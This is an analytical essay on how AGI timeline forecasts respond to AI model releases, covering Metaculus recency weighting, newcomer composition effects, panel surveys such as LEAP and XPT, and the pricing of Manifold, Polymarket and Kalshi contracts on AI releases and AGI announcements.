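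The human-level-by-2040 question opened in 2016 and closes in 2035, so its forecasts expire by default after a little under two years. Expiry could matter on that question, although its probability is already so high that removing old forecasts could raise it only slightly.

If thousand-day-old forecasts on a popular AGI question started to lapse, the displayed date would become more sensitive to the next release. Those forecasts have almost no weight of their own, but they still count in the numbering that determines the weights. If the oldest 1,000 of 1,900 disappeared, the remaining 900 would be renumbered from 1, and the weights would drop more steeply from newest to oldest. The newest 40 forecasts would then hold half the weight, instead of the newest 59.

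### Comparing the two histories

Metaculus keeps both a weighted and an equal-weighted history for its questions, so a researcher can check how much the weighting contributed to a past jump. Metaculus provides the data as a set of spreadsheet files. The procedure is short:

1. Create an access token in the account settings.
2. Request the data for the number in the question's web address, which is 5121 for strong AGI and 3479 for weak AGI.
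3. Ask for both the "recency_weighted" and the "unweighted" aggregates, because the default includes only the first. The first is the community prediction.
4. Switch off the "minimize" option to get every data point.
5. Compare how far each median moved over the same days around a release.

The files also include the number of people contributing to the aggregate at each point. This number would fall suddenly if many forecasts expired at once, and rise if many newcomers joined. For date questions, the files include the aggregate's full probability curve, so one can measure the change in the chance of AGI by 2030, for example. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from measuring shifts in years when the curve has a long tail.

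If the weighted median falls by three years and the unweighted one by two months, as in the example above, a few dozen forecasts probably caused the drop. If both fall by years, a large part of the crowd must have changed its forecasts, or the crowd must have grown a lot. The unweighted median is a poor estimate of current opinion because it includes everyone who has lost interest, but it is more useful as a measure of how widespread a change was.

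Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AGI question, so it is unclear how much of the drops in April 2022 and in 2026 depended on the weighting. The two aggregates can differ. MetaculR, an R package, returns both, and its documentation shows a question on another subject with a weighted median of 71% and an unweighted median of 76.5%. On the strong AGI question in October 2025, a gap of 5.5 percentage points near the median would have corresponded to about a year.

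## New forecasters and changed minds

The average forecast can move by years without anyone changing their mind, even if every forecast has the same weight. Suppose 100 people expect AGI in 2045. A company releases an impressive model, and 40 newcomers join and forecast 2032. The average falls by 3.7 years, to about 2041, although the original 100 still expect 2045. This is a composition effect, a change in an aggregate caused by a change in who is forecasting.

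The size of the effect depends on how a site combines forecasts. A simple median of the 140 AGI dates would stay at 2045, because most people still say 2045. A simple mean would move about four years earlier. Metaculus's community prediction would move more than ten years earlier, most of the way to 2032, because recency weighting gives the newest 40 forecasts about 87% of the weight.

### Splitting a change into parts

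To separate changed minds from new arrivals, a researcher has to follow individual forecasters. Some people forecast both before and after a release, some join in between, and some leave. The change in a simple average is then

change = (S₁ − S₀) + a(N − S₁) + d(S₀ − L)

where

- S₀ and S₁ are the average dates, before and after, of the people who stayed;
- N is the newcomers' average date, and a is their share of the later crowd;
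- L is the average date of the people who left, and d is their share of the earlier crowd.

The term S₁ − S₀ measures changed minds, a(N − S₁) measures arrivals, and d(S₀ − L) measures departures. In the example nobody revises or leaves, so arrivals account for the whole change of 40/140 × (2032 − 2045), or −3.7 years.

Now suppose that 20 of the original 100 also revise their dates, from 2045 to 2040. The original group's average falls by one year, to 2044. The newcomers' dates are 12 years earlier than that, which lowers the overall average by another 3.4 years. Newcomers account for about three-quarters of the total fall of 4.4 years.

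Another correct split compares the newcomers with the stayers' original date of 2045, which attributes 3.7 years to arrivals and 0.7 to changed minds. A careful study would report both splits. They differ more when many people revise their forecasts and many join at the same time, which is likely in the week of a famous release.

The formula works for probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2030, because the curve behind the community prediction is an average of individual probabilities. Changes in median dates do not split as neatly. With recency weighting, a and d become shares of the weight, and the formula needs one more term for stayers who gain or lose weight relative to each other. The calculation requires every forecast, its date and a label that links each person's forecasts over time, so a history of the aggregate is not enough.

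### How fast the crowd grew

| Metaculus question | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Early 2020 | About 20 |
| Weak AGI | Start of April 2022 | 298 |
| Weak AGI | Late October 2025 | About 1,700 |
| Strong AGI | June 2026 | More than 1,900 |
| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Late October 2025 | 332 |
| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | June 2026 | 344 |

More than four in five of the people forecasting on the weak question in late 2025 had joined since April 2022. A chart of the question's median over those years therefore compares two largely different groups of people.

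Metaculus's data files should contain forecaster counts for the weeks around the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later models, but nobody seems to have published those counts or a comparison of newcomers with long-standing forecasters on an AGI question. It is therefore unknown how much of any jump in AGI forecasts came from newcomers.

The average rate of growth suggests that new forecasters could matter a good deal. About 33 people a month joined the weak question between April 2022 and October 2025. If the strong question grew at a similar rate, an average of about 45 people joined it during the six-week windows that Andrews and Farboodi used to sort releases into good and bad news. By Metaculus's rule of thumb, that is about enough to change the result substantially, and the number was presumably higher after famous releases. Andrews and Farboodi sort releases by the median alone, so a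 release that attracted optimists would look the same as one that changed people's minds.

The forecast date moved later around 13 of the 30 releases. That would hardly ever happen if newcomers always had shorter timelines than the existing crowd and nobody else revised. Either some groups of newcomers were fairly sceptical, or existing forecasters moved their dates later by enough to outweigh the newcomers.

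#### A limit for April 2022

The number of newcomers limits how far they could have moved an equal-weighted aggregate, even when their individual forecasts are unknown. In spring 2022, the weak AGI question grew from 284 forecasters to 354 in about a month, so newcomers made up 20% of the later group. Over roughly the same period, the displayed chance of weak AGI by October 2042 rose from 50% to about 72%.

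With equal weights, the newcomers could not have caused that rise alone. Even if all 70 had been certain of weak AGI by 2042, the average would have risen only to 60%. With recency weighting, the newcomers held about 87% of the weight if no existing forecaster updated, so an average forecast of 75% from them would have been enough to cause the rise.

The displayed drop of April 2022 is as consistent with nobody changing their mind that month as with 70 existing forecasters revising their forecasts and the newcomers agreeing with the old crowd. If the equal-weighted history shows the chance rising above 60%, some existing forecasters must have changed their minds.

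The question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence offers a partial check on whether existing forecasters changed their minds in 2026, because it gained few new ones, only 12 between late October 2025 and June 2026. Its median still fell from 32.6 months in October to 28.1 on the list from the second half of 2026. Twelve newcomers can hold more than a quarter of the weight on a question of that size, so they may have contributed to the drop, but some existing forecasters probably revised their forecasts too.

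### Groups that keep the same members

Asking the same people before and after a release is a better way to find out whether it changed their minds. Several groups have come close to doing this, though none used Metaculus's strong or weak question.

#### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year. The group met on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, to redo its AGI forecast (Samotsvety, 2023). It defined AGI as a system that can pass a demanding Turing test against a person who knows more than 95% of the population does and can consult experts. The test excluded robotics.

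Eight members gave numbers. On average, they put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. In its previous similar forecast, apparently published in late 2022, the group put the chance at 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100.

Samotsvety described the old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That seems fair for 2100 but not for 2042. If the probability is spread evenly between 2030 and 2050, the new chance of AGI by late 2042 is about 50%, nearly 20 points higher than before.

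The participants were almost the same both times. One substitution could matter in a group of only eight, but even replacing the most sceptical member with a copy of the least sceptical one would raise the average chance of AGI by 2050 by about four points, which is less than the actual increase. So most of the increase must have come from people changing their minds, unless the earlier question was worded very differently.

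ChatGPT may have had only a small part in this. The group gave several reasons for the change:

- They had spent more time thinking about the question.
- They relied less on statistical rules that estimate a date from very little evidence, and more on how AI might progress year by year.
- They had used the latest systems a good deal and had seen other people build new applications on them.
- Microsoft was negotiating a further investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

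Over roughly the same winter, the strong median on Metaculus moved from 2040 to 2038, which probably corresponds to a change of only a few percentage points in probability. Samotsvety, a small group with stable membership, changed its forecast more than Metaculus's large, open community. However, Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. Such people may also be quicker to revise their forecasts.

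#### The XPT forecasters

The 2022 tournament that Hadshar reports on, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), had 169 participants. According to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI or other risks. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The institute surveyed them between November 2022 and February 2023, starting shortly before ChatGPT's release, and 78 superforecasters (about 88%) and 59 experts (about 74%) responded.

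One question appeared in both the tournament and the survey. It asked for the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which some researchers use as a sign of transformative AI. The medians for people who responded to the survey were as follows:

| Group | Tournament | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
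| AI experts only | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The AI experts may not have changed their minds, even though their answers as a group became much more sceptical during the months when ChatGPT appeared. Five of them answered the question in the tournament and 23 in the survey, so the shift could come entirely from the other 18. Such a composition effect can appear even in a group with fixed membership, because people choose which questions to answer.

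The superforecasters' figure hardly moved, which suggests that ChatGPT did not change their view of extreme growth, but the survey was not precise enough to support a stronger conclusion. Superforecasters gave the same growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 when the question used the term "transformative AI". This was higher than their figure for 2100, even though growth by 2070 cannot be more likely than growth by 2100. The change of wording affected their forecasts more than the passing of those months did.

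The survey also asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters' median was 13%. In the tournament they had expected "advanced AI" by 2060. The two answers aren't comparable, because the tournament's tests for advanced AI were much easier to meet than the survey's definition of AGI, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Treating them as one series would wrongly suggest that superforecasters had made their AGI forecast decades later just as ChatGPT came out.

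#### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave nine months earlier. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results.

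The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture.

The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, so people joining or leaving between waves could not affect the change. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

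These modest averages hide larger individual changes. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level, so most of the large changes cancelled out. If forecasters on Metaculus behave similarly, the median could stay the same after a release that changed many people's minds.

Dropout is harder to estimate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. If the first wave was about the same size, roughly a fifth of its members did not complete the eighth wave. Those who remained may follow AI more closely than those who left, in which case the average change for the original panel would have been different.

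GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview all came out in the nine months between the two waves, so their effects cannot be separated using the panel's forecasts. The eighth wave included a question about AGI dates, but there are no earlier answers to compare. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

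*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. When disagreement is that large, replacing some of the forecasters can easily move an average more than new evidence does.

#### Named forecasters

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects revisions that forecasters published under their own names. Their forecasts mostly moved to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026, as the strong median on Metaculus did. Newcomers cannot explain this reversal, because the same people made the forecasts throughout. Changed minds therefore probably caused at least part of the reversal on Metaculus too. But people who publish a revision have usually changed their view, so the collection may exaggerate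 how much a typical forecaster moved.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, have made large revisions in both directions. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that is better than the best company engineers moved later during 2025, to 2029, and Lifland's moved to about 2032. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

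Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November 2026, the month Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

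Their main evidence was a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. From this they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo had earlier forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Someone who saw only the dates could easily have attributed the change in their forecasts to the two new models.

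### Excitement or knowledge

If newcomers did cause much of a jump on Metaculus, their reasons for joining determine whether the new date is better than the old one.

New forecasters may have joined out of excitement, just as surprise brings existing forecasters back to revise. If people joined the weak question in April 2022 because its forecast date was moving earlier, and then moved it earlier still, the later part of the shift contained little information about AI. Some forecasters in the XPT also argued for later dates because they thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI.

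Newcomers who move a forecast date earlier are unlikely to be typical members of the public. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. A random sample of the public would probably have made the Metaculus dates later. Newcomers who make them earlier must be enthusiasts or know more about AI than average.

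Alternatively, newcomers may know things that the earlier forecasters do not. By the spring of 2022 the weak question already had forecasters with good records on elections and epidemics, but such records do not guarantee an understanding of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's superforecasters had put the probability of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and its AI experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

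One surprise proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when comparing several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

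When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

If the newcomers were mostly AI specialists, the record since 2022 suggests that the earlier forecasters should have listened to them. The specialists' AGI dates could still be wrong, because someone can predict test scores well and misjudge how much those scores matter. If the newcomers were mostly enthusiasts without special knowledge, their early dates may have been closer to the truth than the earlier forecasters' dates only because progress happened to be fast.

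Metaculus could use its own records to distinguish between the two explanations. It could compare the accuracy of newcomers and long-standing forecasters on resolved short-range AI questions that both groups answered. It could also follow people who joined in the week of a release. If excitement brought them, their predicted dates should move toward those of long-standing forecasters when they next update. Neither test works for people who forecast once and never return, and they may be a large share of those who join in such a week.

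## How prices on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi respond

Most of the money bet on AI seems to go into contracts about events a few weeks or months away, such as a model's release date or leaderboard rank, and their prices can swing within hours of a launch. The real-money contracts on AGI attract so little trading that their prices may lag well behind opinion. With more trading, they should be a cleaner measure than Metaculus of how a release changes AGI timelines, because the latest trade sets a market's price, so old forecasts don't linger in it, and newcomers can move it only by staking something.

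### What the contracts pay on

| The contract pays on | Main sites | Example | What moves the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by a given year | Manifold | *AGI When?* | Views about AI progress and about how strict the test is |
| A company announcing AGI | Polymarket, Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Views about what OpenAI will say, and when |
| The top-ranked model on a date | Polymarket, Kalshi | Best AI model at the end of August | Small gaps between rival models, and the ranking rules |
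| A model's release date | Polymarket, Kalshi | GPT-5 out by 10 August | Company schedules, hints and leaks |

Only the Manifold contracts approximate an AGI timeline. A market with one share for each year produces a probability curve like that of a Metaculus date question.

A contract that pays when a company announces AGI may not track whether AGI exists. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* displays what appears to be Kalshi's version, which pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, without requiring independent confirmation. OpenAI could adopt a loose definition and announce AGI early. People who bet on Yes could also lose if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet, or if Google built it first.

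Contracts on which company has the best model depend only on who is ahead, so their prices might not change if every company's models became ten times as capable overnight. Release-date contracts indicate when a company will release a model but not how good it will be.

### The GPT-5 launch

The clearest price reaction on record came in a contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August 2025. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with "style control" switched off. Style control corrects for votes that models win through long or neatly formatted answers. A tie would go to the company that came first alphabetically, so Google would beat OpenAI.

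GPT-5 came out on 7 August and took first place on Arena's default table, but Google's price rose and OpenAI's fell. Mowshowitz (2025) explained in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the default table applied style control, while the contract used the scores without it, and GPT-5 was not ahead on those scores.

At least one trader had spotted the difference. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes how bettors look for clues on social media and ranking sites. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, saw that people were misreading one of these sites and bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini. According to Raab, he made $10,000 in a few hours as other bettors came to agree with him. If that was all profit, the price of his shares more than tripled. Since a share can't be worth more than a dollar, he must have paid 31 cents or less, a price that implied at most a 31% chance for Google.

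Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5 had fallen short of expectations, since traders had expected it to lead even under the contract's rules. That probably explains part of the swing. But if many traders were looking at the wrong table, some of the swing only corrected their mistake about the rules. The contract also pays only the winner, so the contract's shares for a company can lose most of their value if its model falls a single point behind.

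Nobody seems to have published AGI contract prices from that day, so we can't check directly whether they moved too, but they had little reason to. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford kept a median AGI date of 2033 and called the model neither a disappointment nor a reason to shorten timelines. Wildeford had predicted that GPT-5 would succeed half the time at METR software tasks that take a person 2 hours 54 minutes. The measured figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, well within the range Wildeford expected. Nvidia's share price also hardly reacted. Anyone who used the "best model" price to measure AI progress would have seen a dramatic setback that day, even though Wildeford's AGI forecast did not change.

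The contract attracted $7.5 million in trades, and trading across all AI prediction markets reached about $20 million that month. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* quotes a Kalshi spokesperson calling the company's markets "extremely efficient". Traders corrected this error within hours, but until then anyone who read the rules carefully could buy Google shares at a third of their later price.

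### Prices that move before a launch

Polymarket also had a contract on whether GPT-5 would come out by 10 August. It required a release to the general public, so an open beta or waiting list counted but a closed beta did not. Struct, a site that compiles Polymarket data, lists 12,044 transactions by 1,481 traders, totaling about $3 million.

These prices reflected news of GPT-5 well before its launch. Björkegren noted that the market on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise four days early. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a 75% chance of a release by 10 August. It attributed this to Sam Altman's podcast appearance, his posts on X and leaks to the press. It also mentioned speculation that the new accounts making large purchases belonged to insiders.

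Similar suspicions followed the release of GPT-5.2 on Thursday 11 December 2025. During the week before, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. Four of them together made more than $13,000, according to The Information, a technology news site. It also reported that more companies were making sure their bans on trading with confidential information covered prediction markets. This doesn't prove that the account holders worked at OpenAI, since lucky or attentive traders could have made the same bets.

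GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is a rare case in which a source gives the time of a price move. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* reports that the price of a release by 23 April jumped from 61% to 86% at around 11:36 a.m. on the day before the article. Traders exchanged $342,392 within 24 hours, about 20 times the daily volume reported for the GPT-5.5 market in the site's earlier article, *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model Challenging Market Dynamics*. The site is minor and does not give a time zone, so the figures may be imprecise.

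By the time a company announces a release, the price of a release-date contract may already reflect most of the news. AGI forecasts are different, because forecasters could know that GPT-5 would arrive on Thursday without knowing what it could do. An early rise in the release-date price shows that the date leaked, but it is much weaker evidence that information about the model's abilities leaked too.

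### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2

Nobody seems to have preserved prices from before and after the release of o3 or Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that the markets favoured Google to win the AI race in 2026. According to DeFi Rate, Anthropic then won Polymarket's "best model" contract every month from February to September, and Google took over in October.

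Some prices exist from before GPT-6 Astra's release, but none from the day itself. At some point in the first half of 2026, Struct listed a 17% chance that GPT-6 would come out by 30 June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Despite the release, the September contract went to Anthropic and the October contract went to Google.

The latest price is from 24 November 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the best model and Anthropic 1.45%, which leaves about 1% for OpenAI and everyone else. Google had several Gemini 4 models near the top of Arena at the time. Traders evidently did not expect Anthropic or OpenAI to win on Arena's votes, even after two of the year's most important releases. The price doesn't measure how much those releases advanced AI. Wildeford had argued in 2025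 that typical Arena voters could no longer tell a good model from a great one.

Trading on the two sites' November contracts totaled about $1.95 million, far less than the $7.5 million on the August 2025 contract alone. Kalshi's monthly contracts also name individual models, and none of the three it listed for October won.

A longer Kalshi contract shows how traders handle releases that haven't happened yet. It lets them bet on which company will have the best coding model on 31 December 2026, measured by the coding average on the benchmark site LiveBench. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an article from late August, compares the prices with the forecasts of an eight-member expert panel. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 85.99 points to 83.94, and a share that pays $1 if Anthropic wins cost nearly 60 cents. The panel's median forecast gave Anthropic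 a 35% chance, slightly less than OpenAI's 36.7%.

The panel and the traders probably weighed the coming months differently. Seven of the eight panel members thought the most likely upset was a then-unreleased GPT-5.6 model from Codex, OpenAI's line of coding models. Traders appear to have put more weight on the existing lead. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company outside Kalshi's list would win, in which case all nine of Kalshi's contracts would pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place.

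### Prices for AGI

The Information reported AGI prices in an undated article from about the middle of December 2025. (It refers to the reporter's piece on insider trading, from the Friday after GPT-5.2's release.) The table adds later prices from Solflare, from Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

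| Date | Site | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | 11% to 15% |
| Mid-December 2025 | Manifold | AGI arrives before 2036 | About 50% |
| By April 2026 | Kalshi (apparently) | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15% |
| By April 2026 | Kalshi (apparently) | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | 26% |
| By April 2026 | Kalshi (apparently) | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% |
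| 11 May 2026 | Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 14% |
| Early June 2026 | Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 12% |

The price of Polymarket's contract barely changed during half a year of releases that included Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but traders' opinions may have changed, because the contract had a deadline. It had about twelve and a half months to run in mid-December and seven in early June. If traders had considered an announcement equally likely in every month and learned nothing new, the price should have dropped to between 6% and 9% by June. It was 12%, so either traders had come to think an announcement one and a half to two times as likely in any given month, or too few people were trading to bring the price down.

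Kalshi's three prices imply that, if OpenAI has not announced AGI by the start of 2027, the chance that it will do so is about 13% in each of the next three years. At that rate, the total chance of an announcement passes 50% in late 2030. That is about five years before Manifold's even-odds date for AGI, even though OpenAI is only one of the companies that might build it. The Manifold figure is some months older, and timelines were shortening, which could account for part of the gap. Traders probably also expect OpenAI to use an easier definition than Manifold's. Using the Kalshi prices as an AGI timeline would give a date much too early by Manifold's standard.

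#### Thin trading

When Orrery recorded a price of 14 cents for Polymarket's AGI contract in May, the contract's 24-hour trading volume was $10. By early June its total volume was about $78,000, according to ClearMarket, roughly a hundredth of the volume of the August 2025 "best model" contract. With so little trading, the price may reflect what traders believed days or weeks earlier.

Prices can also be cheap to move. In April 2026, it took about $1,778 to shift the odds of a GPT-5.5 release by five percentage points, in a market with more than $17,000 of trading a day. A company's supporters, or someone who wanted a headline about AGI, could afford to move the price of a quieter contract. Other traders would have only a weak incentive to push it back. Suppose the true chance is 12% and somebody raises the price to 20 cents. A trader who spends $1,000 on No shares at 80 cents can expect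 to make about $100, but has to wait until the end of the year and has a 12% risk of losing the whole $1,000.

### Money tied up for years

Traders will give up a little money to avoid even a short wait. One of the last trades Struct lists for the GPT-5 release contract was a sale of 1,105 shares at 99.9 cents each. The seller gave up about a dollar to get the cash immediately instead of waiting for a practically certain payout.

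Over several years, the cost is much larger. Suppose that a share pays $1 in four years if AGI has arrived, that a trader puts the chance at 30%, and that safe savings earn 4% a year. The expected payout is 30 cents, which is worth less today:

0.30 / 1.04⁴ ≈ 0.256

The trader should pay no more than about 26 cents, so a price of 26% can reflect a belief of 30%.

The same cost applies to people betting against AGI. This trader values a No share at 0.70 / 1.04⁴, or about 60 cents. Because a Yes share and a No share together cost a dollar, the trader buys No only when Yes costs more than 40 cents, and makes no trade when Yes costs between 26 and 40 cents.

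Now suppose a company releases an impressive model and the trader's estimate rises ten percentage points, to 40%. A Yes share is now worth 34 cents to the trader, and buying No makes sense only when Yes costs more than 49 cents. If the price was 35 cents all along, the trader had no reason to trade before the release and has none after it, so the change in the estimate doesn't affect the price.

In general, a buyer of Yes and a buyer of No can agree on a price only if their probabilities differ by at least

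(1 + r)ᵀ − 1

where r is the yearly interest rate and T is the number of years until the payout. At 4%, they must differ by 17 percentage points over four years, but by only about two points over seven months. Long-dated prices therefore respond to releases less than short-dated ones do, even when opinions change by the same amount.

Unlikely outcomes can also stay overpriced because betting against them ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. A trader who sees a 5% chance of AGI within four years gains nothing over that interest by betting against it until the price passes 19 cents. But interest accounts for at most about two points of Polymarket's 12% in June 2026, since the contract had only seven months left.

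All three sites have tried to reduce the cost of tying up funds in long-running bets. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in 2024, which removes most of the cost if the rate is close to what savings accounts pay. Polymarket began paying about 4% a year on positions in 2025, but only in selected long-dated markets. Manifold has at times lent users part of their stake back so they could bet it elsewhere.

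### Disputed outcomes and interested traders

Someone who predicts events correctly can still lose a bet because of its wording. In December 2025, many people had bet that *Time* magazine would choose "AI" as its Person of the Year. *Time* chose the "Architects of AI", and both Kalshi and Polymarket decided that bets on "AI" had lost, as 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports. On Polymarket alone, people had spent more than $6 million on "AI".

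An announcement of AGI could be harder to judge than a magazine cover. Altman might say in an interview that a new model is AGI "by most definitions", and traders would argue about whether that counts. Polymarket relies on a consensus of credible reporting, and according to ClearMarket, its rules have no tie-break if sources disagree. An approved user proposes the outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it. Traders who expect a dispute will pay less for either side, which further weakens the link between the price and their beliefs about AI.

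Inside knowledge affects some contracts more than others. Employees often know a release date days in advance, and their bets make the price more accurate while taking money from other traders. Some OpenAI employees would also know about an AGI announcement shortly before it happened, so the price of that contract might barely move for months and then jump just before the news. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether AGI will arrive before 2036.

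People may also trade AGI shares for reasons other than their forecasts. A programmer who fears being replaced might buy Yes as insurance, which would raise the price above the probability traders assign to AGI. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, would have little use for the payout and would pay less for Yes.

### Play money

Manifold uses play money, so its users have no reason to insure themselves and little reason to reveal a secret by betting on it. They bet mainly for enjoyment, reputation and a higher place in the rankings. With no real money at risk, they can easily bet on a serious opinion about 2036, but also on a careless one, and nobody earns a living by correcting the mistakes.

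Prices can be slow to correct even when the answer is easy. On the day of GPT-5's release, Manifold had a question on whether Pliny, famous for getting around models' safety restrictions, would do so with GPT-5 that day. Mowshowitz thought the answer was obviously yes and was surprised that traders took several hours to agree.

A user who bets play money on a distant year can't use it on questions that resolve next week. Few people will tie up their balance for a decade to correct a distant year that trades one point too high. In a market with a share for each year, this may push the AGI date later. If 20 distant years are each overpriced by one point, the nearer years together lose 20 points. This could help explain why Manifold's even-odds date was about two years later than Metaculus's strong median in the winter of 2025, although Manifold's best-known AGI question does not require a robot.

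## Whether the jumps lasted

A forecast date for AGI that jumps earlier after a release can drift back for two reasons. Forecasters may decide that they overreacted, or time may have passed without AGI arriving, which should make the date later even if they haven't otherwise changed their minds since the week of the release. Only the first is a real reversal, so the effect of waiting has to be subtracted to tell whether a jump lasted.

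### How far waiting alone moves a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The median arrival date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI. Another forecaster spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2025 to the start of 2037, which puts the median at the start of 2031. If 2025 passes without AGI, eleven years remain, and the median moves only half a year, to the middle of 2031.

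In general, if a forecast gave an event probability p of happening in a period that has since passed without it, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave the event a 50% + p/2 chance. In the second example, p is one-twelfth, so the new median is mid-2031, when the old forecast reached 54%. The date slips furthest when a forecast puts a lot of probability on the near future and little on the years just after the median.

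Wiblin gives a reason real forecasts might have that shape. AI companies have been expanding by taking chips, electricity and staff from the rest of the economy, and by about 2032 there will be much less left to take. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall. A forecaster who agrees would move their AGI date only a little in the quiet years before 2028, but after that would push it back by more than a year for each year that passed without AGI.

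On Wiblin's figures, the median forecast date for strong AGI moved 28 months later over the year to January 2026. A year passing without AGI would by itself move the median about 12 months later if forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, or about 6 months later if they spread their probability evenly over a fixed period. If either model is roughly right, at least 16 months of the shift had some other cause.

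The lengthening looks larger when measured from the earliest median. A copy of the Metaculus question page from no later than 22 February 2025 shows a median of 4 April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a forum essay from later that year, also gives 2030 as the site's forecast in early 2025. The median of November 2033 is 43 months later. But part of that shift would be expected even if forecasters hadn't changed their minds, because the February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI within 20 months. A smooth curve close to its quartiles has about 14% of its probability in the eleven months to late January 2026. Those months passing without AGI should have moved the median about 19 months later, which leaves about 24 months to be explained by forecasters changing their minds.

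Stale forecasts on Metaculus lack this adjustment because they still assign probability to days that have already passed. The displayed date can therefore move later too slowly for months, then catch up when forecasters return to the page, perhaps because a new model has come out.

### Which jumps survived

With a constant yearly chance as the allowance for waiting, the share of a jump that forecasters have undone is

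share undone = (months the date has moved back − months elapsed) / months of the original jump

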